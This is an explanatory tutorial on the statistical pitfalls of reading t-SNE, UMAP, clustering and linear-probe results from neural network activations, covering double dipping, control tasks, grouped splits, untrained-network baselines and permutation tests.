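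The jump can occur in plots of human genetic data as well as in plots of photographs. In de Bodt and colleagues' genetic plots, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one ancestry cluster instead of between two. A reader would see sharply separate populations even though the genes vary more gradually.

### Faults of the graph and faults of the layout

When an expected group is missing or broken up, the cause may be the neighbour graph or the layout. If the graph doesn't connect the duck photographs to one another, the layout can't reliably place them together. If the graph connects them but the plot still splits them, the problem is in the layout.

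van der Hoorn and colleagues test the graph before anyone draws a plot, using labels for the groups that the researcher expects. For point $i$, let $S_i$ be the linked points with the same label and $D_i$ the linked points with a different one, and let $v_{ij}$ be the strength of each link. The precision of the point is

$$P_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in S_i}v_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in S_i}v_{ij}+\sum_{j\in D_i}v_{ij}}$$

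A duck with 90 per cent of its link strength going to other ducks has a precision of 0.9.

Precision alone favours tiny neighbourhoods, because a duck linked only to its closest duck scores 1. So there is also a recall for labels, which is different from the neighbour recall above:

$$\frac{|S_i|}{|S_i|+\alpha|F_i|+(1-\alpha)|U_i|}$$

Here $F_i$ contains the ducks without a direct link to duck $i$, and $U_i$ contains those that duck $i$ can't reach even through a chain of other ducks. A full score requires direct links between all the ducks when $\alpha=1$, but only a chain of ducks joining them when $\alpha=0$.

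They computed these values for a version of Distill's three clusters of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, precision was 1 but recall was very low, and the plot showed many small fragments. At 5, chains of links joined the points within each cluster, and at 68 every point was linked to all the others in its cluster. Above that, links to other clusters appeared. Precision was 0.92 at a perplexity of 80 and 0.37 at 149, when most of the link strength went to the wrong clusters.

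In one UMAP plot of the brain fibres, one bundle split another in two. Recall with $\alpha=0$ was very high for the split bundle, so the graph connected its halves, and a second run with the same settings drew it in one piece. The split was therefore an error in the layout. The graph also linked some of the split bundle's points to the bundle between its halves, so the closeness of the two bundles came from the graph.

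The labels may be wrong too. Another dataset had 735 recordings of human activity with six labels, but its UMAP graph suggested only three groups. Recordings of one activity had 97 per cent of their link strength with each other. The other five activities formed two groups, one mixing two activities and the other mixing three. A researcher who expected six clumps might have kept changing the perplexity to find them.

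Using the labels to choose the perplexity is a form of cherry-picking, so precision and recall are better used to explain a plot than to adjust it until it agrees with the hypothesis.

### The dispute over whether to draw these plots

In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that distortion makes t-SNE and UMAP plots counterproductive even for exploring data. Their argument is about gene data, where the table has one row per cell and one column per gene.

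Chari and Pachter's best-known argument is a plot in the shape of an elephant. They trained a neural network, called Picasso, to place cells inside any chosen outline while preserving some of the distances between cells. They then scored its plots by how well the distances between cell types and the spread within each type matched those in the full data. The elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. They inferred that the shapes in ordinary plots are as arbitrary as the elephant.

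In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (2024), Lause, Berens and Kobak reproduced these scores but rejected the inference. Both scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, over 90 per cent of cells could be classified correctly from their nearest dots, against less than 62 per cent in the elephant and PCA plots. Neighbour recall with $k=10$ was above 0.15 for t-SNE and UMAP and below 0.05 for the other two. The cell types came from clustering, which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, so Lause and colleagues also simulated cells with known types and got the same result.

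This seems to me to answer the objection based on the elephant-shaped plot. If an arbitrary shape scores as well as t-SNE on two measures, that may only show that the measures are a poor test. Neighbour recall easily separates the two.

Chari and Pachter's figures on neighbours imply less distortion than they first seem to. They report that the sets of 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection had an average Jaccard distance above 0.7, where 1 means no overlap. But a cell that keeps 14 of its 30 neighbours already has a distance of about 0.70, because the two sets together contain 46 different cells, of which 14 are shared, and $1-14/46 \approx 0.70$. Lause and colleagues' recall values, all below 0.4, indicate much the same loss.

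In their reply, Lause and colleagues report much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the full gene space, and they suggest that distances between cells in so many dimensions may not be worth preserving. That may be right if the aim is to see the cell types. But the higher scores also mean that the plots overstate how separate the types are, which matters if the aim is to measure that separation.

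The reply deals only with the elephant, and some of Chari and Pachter's other examples are harder to dismiss. In one, they combined two sets of pancreas cells using two methods. Both methods mixed the sets to a similar degree in the full space, but the UMAP plots showed good mixing for one method and almost none for the other. Someone who plots the activations of two networks together to see whether they overlap could be misled in the same way. They can avoid this by counting, in the full space, how many of each activation's nearest neighbours come from the same network.

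Another test used UMAP to place evenly scattered random points on an existing map of cells, and the points took on the map's structure. New activations that land in the old clumps may therefore be there only because UMAP fits new points to the existing map. Checking their distances to the old activations in the full activation space would show whether they belong there.

de Bodt and colleagues side with careful use. They are not neutral referees, since Kobak is among them and so is McInnes, who helped to create UMAP. But they give examples of plots that led to something checkable, such as unexpected clusters of retracted papers, duplicated samples and wrong labels. They also say that a two-dimensional plot should not support definitive statements about the data, and that clustering or classification should use the data in more dimensions.

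Lause and colleagues and Chari and Pachter both oppose using the dots for quantitative analysis. They still disagree about whether looking at such a plot helps researchers find good hypotheses. Chari and Pachter fear that people will adjust the settings until the plot shows what they expected, and evidence on actual practice partly supports them. Cashman and colleagues found that researchers often use these plots to confirm ideas as well as find them, and de Bodt and colleagues cite Jeon and colleagues (2025) on how frequent misuse is.

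## Testing a pattern in the full space with probes and held-out data

To test a pattern from a plot, the researcher restates it as a prediction about the activations themselves. If the animal photographs form two clumps, the 512-number activations should fall into two groups with few in between. If the dots change colour smoothly with a game agent's expected score, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers should predict that score for new frames. If the days of the week form a ring, two directions found from half of the sentences should put the days from the other half in the right order around a circle. These tests use the full activations, so distortion in the plot can't affect the result.

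### Two groups or one cloud

The obvious test for clumps is to run a clustering algorithm on the activations. Running it on the plot coordinates would only find the gaps that t-SNE or UMAP produced. A common choice is k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. K-means doesn't use a neighbour graph, so it doesn't repeat the calculation behind the plot.

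k-means returns two groups even from a single round cloud, so the researcher needs to know how good a split one cloud would give. A simple way is to compute the average and covariance matrix of the 3,000 activations, draw 3,000 artificial points from a single Gaussian with the same average and covariance, split them with k-means, and record the silhouette score. After 100 repetitions, the artificial scores might lie between 0.05 and 0.07. A score of 0.12 for the real activations would then rule out a single Gaussian cloud. It wouldn't rule out a single cloud of some other shape, such as one with a long tail on one side.

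The researcher can also check whether the split is stable by dividing the photographs at random into two halves, clustering each half separately, and using each half's group averages to sort all 3,000 photographs. Two unrelated sortings into equal groups would agree on about 50 per cent of the photographs, so agreement on 95 per cent means that the split doesn't depend on a few odd inputs. But k-means consistently cuts a single elongated cloud across its middle, so the two sortings can agree almost perfectly even when there is no gap. Running the same check on the artificial clouds shows how much agreement to expect in that case.

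The number of groups chosen also matters. In an example from *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026), k-means has to find three groups in data that contain two, so it cuts one true group in half. The halves have very different averages in the sample, although all their points come from a population with a single average.

### Testing groups on the data that suggested them

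A standard significance test between the two groups, which many researchers would run next, nearly always finds a highly significant difference, because the algorithm formed the groups to be different.

Two halves of a dataset can differ significantly even when the data have no groups. If 3,000 points along one line are drawn from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and split in the middle, the upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. With 1,500 points in each half, this difference of 1.6 is more than 70 standard errors, and two are usually enough for significance.

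Statisticians call this double dipping. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, point out that a function in Seurat, a popular package for single-cell data, has this problem. They also show that splitting the data, the usual remedy, fails. They clustered half of a dataset of pure noise, assigned each point in the other half to a cluster according to its three nearest neighbours in the first half, and ran the significance test on the second half. Across 2,000 simulated datasets, the test still produced far too many false positives.

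The bell curve shows why. If a cut chosen from the first half of the data falls near zero, the points in the second half that are above it still average about 0.8, and those below it about −0.8. These points had no influence on the cut, but their own positions still determine which side they fall on.

Splitting the data works if the researcher tests the second half for a gap between the two groups instead of a difference in their averages. They draw a line through the two group averages from the first half, then plot a histogram of the held-out activations' positions along it. A single Gaussian cloud gives one peak along any line chosen in advance, while two well-separated groups give two peaks with a dip between them.

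Splitting the data can also test what the groups mean. If a researcher notices ducks and seals in one clump and thinks of "water", the same photographs can't be used to confirm that idea, because the idea came from them. A person can instead label the habitat in held-out photographs without seeing the activations, so the labels could disagree with the clumps.

Gao and colleagues' solution uses all the data but corrects the significance test. In one of their examples, the averages of two clusters are 4 apart. If the clusters were moved to less than 2.8 apart, the algorithm would no longer find them, so nobody would test them. The corrected test therefore compares 4 only with the distances above 2.8 that chance would produce. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) provides a corresponding test for k-means.

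*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to clusters found in a network's activations. The extended method tests whether the inputs in two such clusters differ in a particular feature. It requires a network that was trained on other data and is built only from piecewise linear steps, which excludes standard transformers. It also assumes Gaussian noise with a known covariance. For activations, the covariance is usually unknown, and estimating it either increases false positives or weakens the test.

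Even a valid positive result from these tests shows only that the averages differ. If the activations lie along a continuum, the two ends have different averages, so the test will correctly report a difference even though there is no gap. The histogram is a better check for a gap.

### Reading a label from the activations

When the researcher has a specific property in mind, a probe tests for it more directly than clustering does. A linear probe multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "water" if the total exceeds a threshold and "land" otherwise. Training finds the weights that best reproduce the labels of some photographs, and the researcher then counts the probe's errors on others.

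A probe can be highly accurate even when the activations don't form clusters. Suppose one direction in the full space tracks the brightness of the photograph, and brightness varies smoothly. If a researcher labels everything above the median "bright" and the rest "dark", a probe can classify new photographs almost perfectly, even though there is no gap between the groups.

A probe can also tell groups apart when irrelevant detail has pushed their silhouette score close to 0. Suppose "water" raises each of the 512 numbers by 0.2, while unrelated detail makes each number vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The shifts put the group averages $0.2\times\sqrt{512}\approx4.5$ apart, which is enough for the best linear probe to label about 99 per cent of new photographs correctly. But two photographs from the same group are typically 32.0 apart and two from different groups 32.3, so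 the silhouette score is only about 0.01.

Nor does overlap in the plot imply that the information is absent, as the hard property that PCA left out has already shown.

Probe accuracy is often too high to use for comparisons. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) trained linear probes for 164 contrasts between two kinds of input. On trained versions of the model, the median accuracy was at least 0.998, and between 145 and 148 of the contrasts reached 0.99 or more. Accuracy with shuffled labels was 0.50, so the probes were detecting a real difference between the inputs, but their accuracy couldn't show which contrasts the model represented most clearly.

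A failed probe is weak evidence that a property is absent from the activations if the probe had little training data. In *Before the Choice* (2026), the score on one control property rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the number of training examples grew from about 218 to 421 and 852. Stopping at 218 would have underestimated what the activations contained. A plot of the score against the number of training examples shows whether it is still rising.

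### Why only held-out accuracy counts

Like a projection fitted to labels, a linear probe can separate groups assigned by coin toss. On 512 numbers it has 513 adjustable values, the 512 weights and the threshold. Suppose it trains on 500 photographs with coin-toss labels. Write $y_i=1$ for heads and $y_i=-1$ for tails, and look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ with

$$w\cdot x_i+b=y_i\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,500$$

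These 500 linear equations with 513 unknowns have a solution for every set of labels, provided the activations are in general position, meaning they have no special alignment such as three points on one line. The probe therefore gets 100 per cent of the coin tosses right on its training photographs, but only 50 per cent on new ones.

In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can separate three points that form a triangle into two classes, however the points are labelled. With four points at the corners of a square, a line can do this for 14 of the 16 possible labellings. It fails for the two in which opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

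Adding photographs gradually reduces a probe's ability to fit random labels. For points in general position, a probe with 513 adjustable values can perfectly fit exactly half of all labellings of 1,026 points, nearly all labellings of 900, and hardly any of 1,150. With 3,000 photographs, a perfect fit to labels assigned by coin toss is practically impossible, but a probe fitted by least squares would still get about two thirds of its training labels right.

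Real probing datasets are often in this range. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six text datasets at 28 layers each and found that a linear boundary could split the training set without error in 152 of the 168 cases. The labels in these datasets were meaningful, so the separation may partly reflect real information, but training accuracy can't show how much.

Distances between groups have the same weakness. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) warns that the distance between two group averages, measured relative to the spread within the groups, is greatly inflated when the activations have as many dimensions as there are samples. It recommends cross-fitting, which estimates the direction and spread from one part of the data and measures the separation on another.

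Held-out data also stops being a fair test of the best result once it has been used to choose that result. If 28 layers contain no information about a label and a researcher tests a probe at each of them on the same 100 photographs, the best layer will score about 60 per cent by luck (assuming that the layers' errors are independent). The researcher therefore needs three sets of photographs: one for training the probes, one for choosing the layer and settings, and one for a single final test.

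### Control tasks

Held-out accuracy doesn't show what information a probe uses. In a language model, a probe for parts of speech could identify each word from the activations and learn that "dog" is usually a noun. It would do well on new sentences because they contain mostly the same words.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can memorise labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can predict these labels only by identifying the word and memorising its label. If the labels were shuffled across individual examples instead, nothing memorised in training would help on new sentences, so every probe would score at chance and the test would not detect memorisation.

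They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Using activations from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, they compared linear probes with small neural networks that have one hidden layer:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
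| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task, but it could memorise almost any labels for the words. Cutting it from 1,000 hidden units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably help. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, scoring 71.2 per cent on labels that have nothing to do with language.

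Selectivity also affected the comparison of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, and that the probe predicted parts of speech from the identity of the words. The higher accuracy may therefore not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. The water animals example has a similar problem if the probe can detect the blue background.

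### The dispute over selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to this use of control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so a researcher who maximises selectivity chooses a probe that is bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since knowing a language requires a lot of it. They argue that researchers who want to measure how much information the activations contain should use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

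They then show that pursuing this aim reveals almost nothing. Computing activations from a sentence can't add information to what the sentence already contains, and it loses none because different sentences almost always produce different activations. The activations therefore contain the same amount of information about grammar as the text. Similarly, a sufficiently powerful probe could find the duck in a photograph's raw pixels.

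This seems to settle part of the dispute. Saying that the layer contains information about habitat tells us almost nothing unless we also know how easily a simple calculation can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend studying ease of extraction, though they don't define it. A linear probe is a crude measure of it, but it is relevant because the next layer also begins by taking weighted sums.

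They prefer to compare the activations with a simpler representation. For parts of speech, the activations of the language model BERT gave more information than fixed word vectors, which ignore the surrounding sentence, in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, the activations gave at most 12 per cent more information. A researcher with animal photographs could likewise compare a probe trained on the activations with one trained on the average colour of each photograph.

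Control tasks also assume that random labels measure only the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, because its method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task and so looked like the least selective probe, while its other experiments suggested the opposite. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) defends random controls and concludes that randomising the labels is equivalent to randomising the representations. Instead of accuracy, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This number reflects both the probe's errors and the effort of learning the probe.

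Control tasks are still used despite these objections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as the check on a probe's capacity. But recent work adapts the control to whatever shortcut the probe could exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's written reasoning will work. Transplants of early states work more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gives every position its own random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperform it.

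A control of this kind may not make sense if the task offers nothing to memorise. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) rejects control tasks for character counting on these grounds. With the animal photographs, a probe could memorise the nature reserve where each was taken. If there are 60 reserves, the control gives each one a random label, and a high score means that the probe can recognise the reserve.

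### New samples, new groups and new distributions

A random split holds out individual samples, which is enough only if the samples are independent. Exact duplicates are the simplest violation of this condition. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control comparison that should have been uninformative, but the probe scored close to perfect because identical activations were on both sides of the split. Keeping all copies on the same side removed the problem.

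Near-copies can also push the score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used examples that come in pairs with opposite labels. When a random split separates a pair, the test example closely resembles a training example with the opposite label.

More often, the samples share a source, such as a speaker, a photographer or a sentence template. The researcher then has to hold out whole groups, as when splitting game data by episode. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a language model's answers to questions about scientists are correct. If the same scientist appears in both training and test questions, a probe can learn regularities about that person instead of signs of a correct answer.

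In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), the related samples are neighbouring positions in one long sequence. Holding out whole sequences made little difference in most cases, but probe performance dropped where the probed quantity changed very slowly. Some of that drop may be due to the narrow range of the training data rather than to related samples, since a slow sequence covers only part of the quantity's possible range.

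Grouping doesn't always change the scores much. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors in worked solutions, and their scores hardly changed when all variants of a problem stayed on the same side of the train-test split. The table gives examples from these papers. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. $R^2$ is the share of a quantity's variance that the probe predicts.

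| Source | What a random split lets the two sides share | Measure | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, layer 8 | Paired examples with opposite labels | Accuracy | 0.244 | 0.56 |
| *When the Wrong Key Wins*, neural network probe on Llama | Questions about the same person | AUROC | 0.904 | 0.765 |
| *When the Wrong Key Wins*, the paper's other probe on Llama | Questions about the same person | AUROC | 0.917 | 0.908 |
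| *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, one slow process | Neighbouring positions | $R^2$ | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Qwen2.5-3B | Variants of one problem | AUROC | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The two probes on Llama used the same questions, but only one lost much accuracy, so the loss depends on the probe as well as the data. Running both splits takes little compute. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* recommends the grouped split as the default and treats the gap between the two scores as a measure of leakage. In its own data, the gap was at most 0.011 because every context appeared with both labels, which is not guaranteed in ordinary text.

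Some choices stay fixed even in a grouped split, because the researcher made them once for the whole dataset. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied attempts to measure whether language models recognise that they are being tested. Researchers average the activations on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on ordinary prompts, and use the resulting direction to score new texts. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and wrapped all 36 combinations around the same tasks.

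Directions found with the same wording but two different sets of tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). With different wordings, the cosine was 0.3749. In four models of one family, the correlation between the score and model size was 0.94 with one wording and −0.82 with another. Noël chose the wordings, and four models are very few, but adding any number of tasks with the same wording would not have revealed this dependence on wording. A claim about recognising tests in general has to be checked on wordings that were not used to find the direction.

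The hardest test uses inputs that differ in kind from the training data. For the habitat claim, these would be ducks on lawns and horses in the sea. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* runs this type of test by training a probe on four kinds of error and testing it on a fifth.

### When a simplified model stops matching the original

A low-dimensional picture can fail on a new distribution, as the bracket-matching experiments in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* showed. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues replaced a network's activations with a simplified version and compared the resulting answers with the original network's.

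Researchers trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. It does this with attention, in which each position produces a list of numbers called a query and compares it with lists called keys from earlier positions. A two-dimensional plot of the second layer's queries and keys, coloured by nesting depth, suggests that the network looks for the latest bracket at the current depth.

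The experimenters simplified these queries and keys either by projecting them onto a few leading directions, much as PCA does, or by replacing each with the nearest cluster average from k-means. They computed the directions and averages from 1,000 training sequences.

With only four dimensions, the simplified network gave the same answers as the original almost every time when the arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified version often disagreed with it. On sequences nested more than 10 deep, the original got about 75 per cent right. A simplified version with eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12 in some cases that the original handled well.

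Friedman and colleagues think the leading directions capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These features are enough for most familiar sequences, but new ones require finer distinctions.

A simplification that didn't depend on data erred in the opposite direction and overstated how well the network generalises. The experimenters made the network attend only to its single best match. This hardly changed its answers except on deeply nested sequences, where the simplified network was slightly more accurate than the original.

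They found similar gaps in somewhat larger models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest where the model had to close a bracket or repeat a name from earlier in the code. For repeated names, simplifying one attention component reduced the agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on other languages. They saw no gap on Java code that was more deeply nested than the training code. All these models were small, and they simplified only one component at a time, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown.

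Including unfamiliar inputs when computing the projection or the clusters may help. Friedman and colleagues expect this to close some of the gaps but not all, because a feature can account for very little variance and still be necessary on difficult inputs.

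## Separating what training produced from what was already there

A probe can pass a held-out test even on an untrained network, for example by separating blue photographs from green ones. To attribute a pattern to training, researchers need baselines, which repeat the same analysis in cases where training can't have produced the pattern.

### Raw inputs, untrained networks and checkpoints

The easiest baseline to run applies the same projection, clustering or probe to the raw inputs, such as pixel values for photographs or word counts for text. If the pixels of the 3,000 animal photographs already form the two clumps, with a similar silhouette score, the clumps in the activations are not evidence of learning. If the pixels don't form them, the clumps may still come from the network's architecture rather than its training. For example, many image classifiers average over neighbouring positions,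 which can bring out a photograph's overall colour even when the weights are random.

The next baseline is therefore an untrained network of the same design, which takes one more pass over the photographs. Random layers preserve more than most people expect. A layer starts by computing weighted sums, and if it computes 512 of them with random weights, the squared distance between two inputs typically changes by only about 6 per cent ($\sqrt{2/512}$), apart from a scale factor that all pairs share. Many networks then set the negative sums to zero. In a wide random layer of this kind, two inputs at an angle $\theta$ come out at an angle $\theta'$ with

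$$\cos\theta'=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

Inputs 90 degrees apart come out about 71 degrees apart, and inputs 60 degrees apart come out about 53 degrees apart. The angles shrink but keep their order, so similar inputs remain neighbours. t-SNE depends mainly on which points are neighbours and adjusts to the distances between them, so it may draw much the same clumps from an untrained network as from the inputs.

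Researchers should compare the trained network with several randomly initialized, untrained ones and report the size of the difference. If a habitat probe scores 97 per cent on the trained network and 88 per cent on the untrained ones, training accounts for an improvement of 9 points. Reporting only the 97 per cent makes the effect of training look much larger.

Earlier layers and checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) show where and when a pattern arises. If a pattern is as strong in the first layer as in the tenth, the later layers may just be passing it on. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows the language model Pythia-160M through training and probes its unembedding vectors, the lists of numbers the model uses to compute a score for each token (a word or piece of a word). The labels for the probes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy,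 with "dog" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal".

Each category keeps the same training and test tokens at every checkpoint, so a change in the split can't explain a rising score. But "dog" and "Dog" are separate tokens, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. If their vectors become more alike as the model trains, the score will rise even if the model learns nothing about animals. The paper therefore repeats the analysis with all forms of a word in the same set.

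### Interpretable features in untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the untrained baseline to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, here 32, from a large collection. Researchers read the texts in which a direction is active to try to work out what it stands for, such as legal language.

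The experimenters trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They sampled 100 directions from each autoencoder and had another language model write an explanation of each one. They scored each explanation by how well that same model could use it to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.

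Heap and colleagues tested several versions of an "untrained" model. The first used Pythia's weights from before training. The second used new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and was generally closer to the trained model, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the weights. The third randomised everything except the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output. Training produced those vectors, so this version can't show what a wholly untrained model would contain.

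In a final control, every occurrence of a token received a new random input vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. The randomised models still gave the same token the same input vector each time, which was apparently enough for many directions to represent single tokens. In the trained models, directions in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, but in the randomised ones they remained active on only one or a few. The explanation score did not reflect this difference because an explanation such as "the token 'dog'" is easy to write and check.

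Other experiments have found clearer differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues found a gap in their own smallest models, and they cite work by Bricken and others in which such scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. They also cite Karvonen and others, who found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts already appear sparsely in the input. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models, and they accept that an autoencoder may be describing a random network correctly. That seems right, since a random network does have a direction for "dog" even though training didn't put it there.

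In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random starting values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of whether directions could be used to edit facts. However, one of the three baselines was only partly random, because its directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting positions. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in that model typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

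The experiments on artificial data make a stronger case because the true features were known. Autoencoders accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

### Shuffled labels and permutation p-values

None of the baselines so far tests whether a pattern follows the label more closely than chance would. For this the researcher shuffles the labels, which needs no new activations. Suppose the habitat labels give the activations a silhouette score of 0.12. The researcher deals the same labels out to the photographs at random, computes the score again, and repeats this $m$ times. If $b$ of the shuffles score at least 0.12, the permutation p-value is

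$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If none of 999 shuffles reaches 0.12, the p-value is (0 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.001. The added 1 counts the real labelling. If the labels had nothing to do with the activations, the real labelling would be like one more shuffle, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Without the added 1, the p-value would be 0, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. A researcher who chose the best of ninety plots and divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 90 needs a p-value of about 0.00056 or less, which requires at least 1,799 shuffles. It is often better to include the choice in the test by scoring all ninety plots for each shuffle, keeping the best score, and comparing the best real score with the best scores from the shuffles.

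The shuffle also has to preserve anything else that could have caused the pattern. Suppose the photographs come from six nature reserves, three with only water animals and three with only land animals, and each reserve has its own light and vegetation. The activations may form six clumps for reasons unrelated to habitat. If the researcher shuffles the labels photograph by photograph, each reserve gets a mixture of labels, the silhouette score drops to about 0, and the p-value is 0.001.

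Shuffling the labels of whole reserves keeps the photographs from each reserve together. There are only 20 ways to choose which three of the six reserves get the label "water", and swapping "water" and "land" doesn't change the score. So at least two of the 20 labellings give the real score, and the p-value can't be lower than 0.1. The 3,000 photographs provide only six independent observations about habitat. Control tasks for probes follow the same principle by giving each word one random label wherever it appears. For frames from a game, the labels need to be shifted in time.

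A significant result says nothing about training, since the raw pixels might pass the same test.

### Simplices and right angles in Gemma

Another baseline repeats the whole analysis with meaningless categories to test whether the claimed shape depends on meaningful ones. One such test started a dispute about the geometry of concepts in language models.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, which has one vector of 2,048 numbers for each of its roughly 256,000 tokens. These vectors are weights, not activations, but plotting them raises the same questions. For each of 957 WordNet concepts, they used a form of linear discriminant analysis to estimate one vector $\ell$ from the tokens belonging to that concept.

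They reported that the vectors for categories such as mammal, bird and fish form a simplex, the general name for a triangle, a tetrahedron and their equivalents in more dimensions. They also reported that a hierarchy appears as a right angle:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0$$

The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a step at right angles to it. This was expected because making the model more likely to name an animal should not change the relative chances of it naming a mammal or a bird.

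In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post in the ICLR 2025 blog track, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same analysis on emotions and on nonsense categories. One nonsense category contains "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine", according to an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. The nonsense categories also formed simplices, and their plots showed the same right angles as the animal plots. Replacing Gemma's vectors with random ones gave similar results.

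Finding a simplex is not evidence of meaningful structure, because random points form one too. Any three points that don't lie on one line form a triangle, and any four that don't lie on one plane form a tetrahedron. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 random points will practically always form a simplex.

Golechha and colleagues attribute the right angles to the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. In 2,048 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.022, so most pairs of random directions are within about 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

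Whitening strengthens this effect. Park and colleagues first subtracted the average unembedding vector $\mu$ from each vector $\gamma$ and rescaled the result using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$g=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\gamma-\mu)$$

A few directions may account for much of the vectors' variance before whitening, which makes the variance equal in every direction. If ten of the 2,048 directions held half of the variance, cosines between unrelated vectors would have a standard deviation of about 0.16. Whitening would reduce this to about 0.022, so almost all such pairs would look nearly orthogonal.

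Whitening also explains why the nonsense plots looked convincing. Suppose the whitened vectors are pure noise in 2048 dimensions, and a category's vector is the average of its 100 words' vectors. Each word contributes a hundredth of that average, which is enough to shift it along the average's direction by $\sqrt{2048/100}$, or about 4.5, standard deviations. The 100 words therefore stand well apart from the rest of the vocabulary, although they have nothing in common. New words from the same category would not, as with any projection fitted to meaningless labels.

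### Which baselines the paper ran

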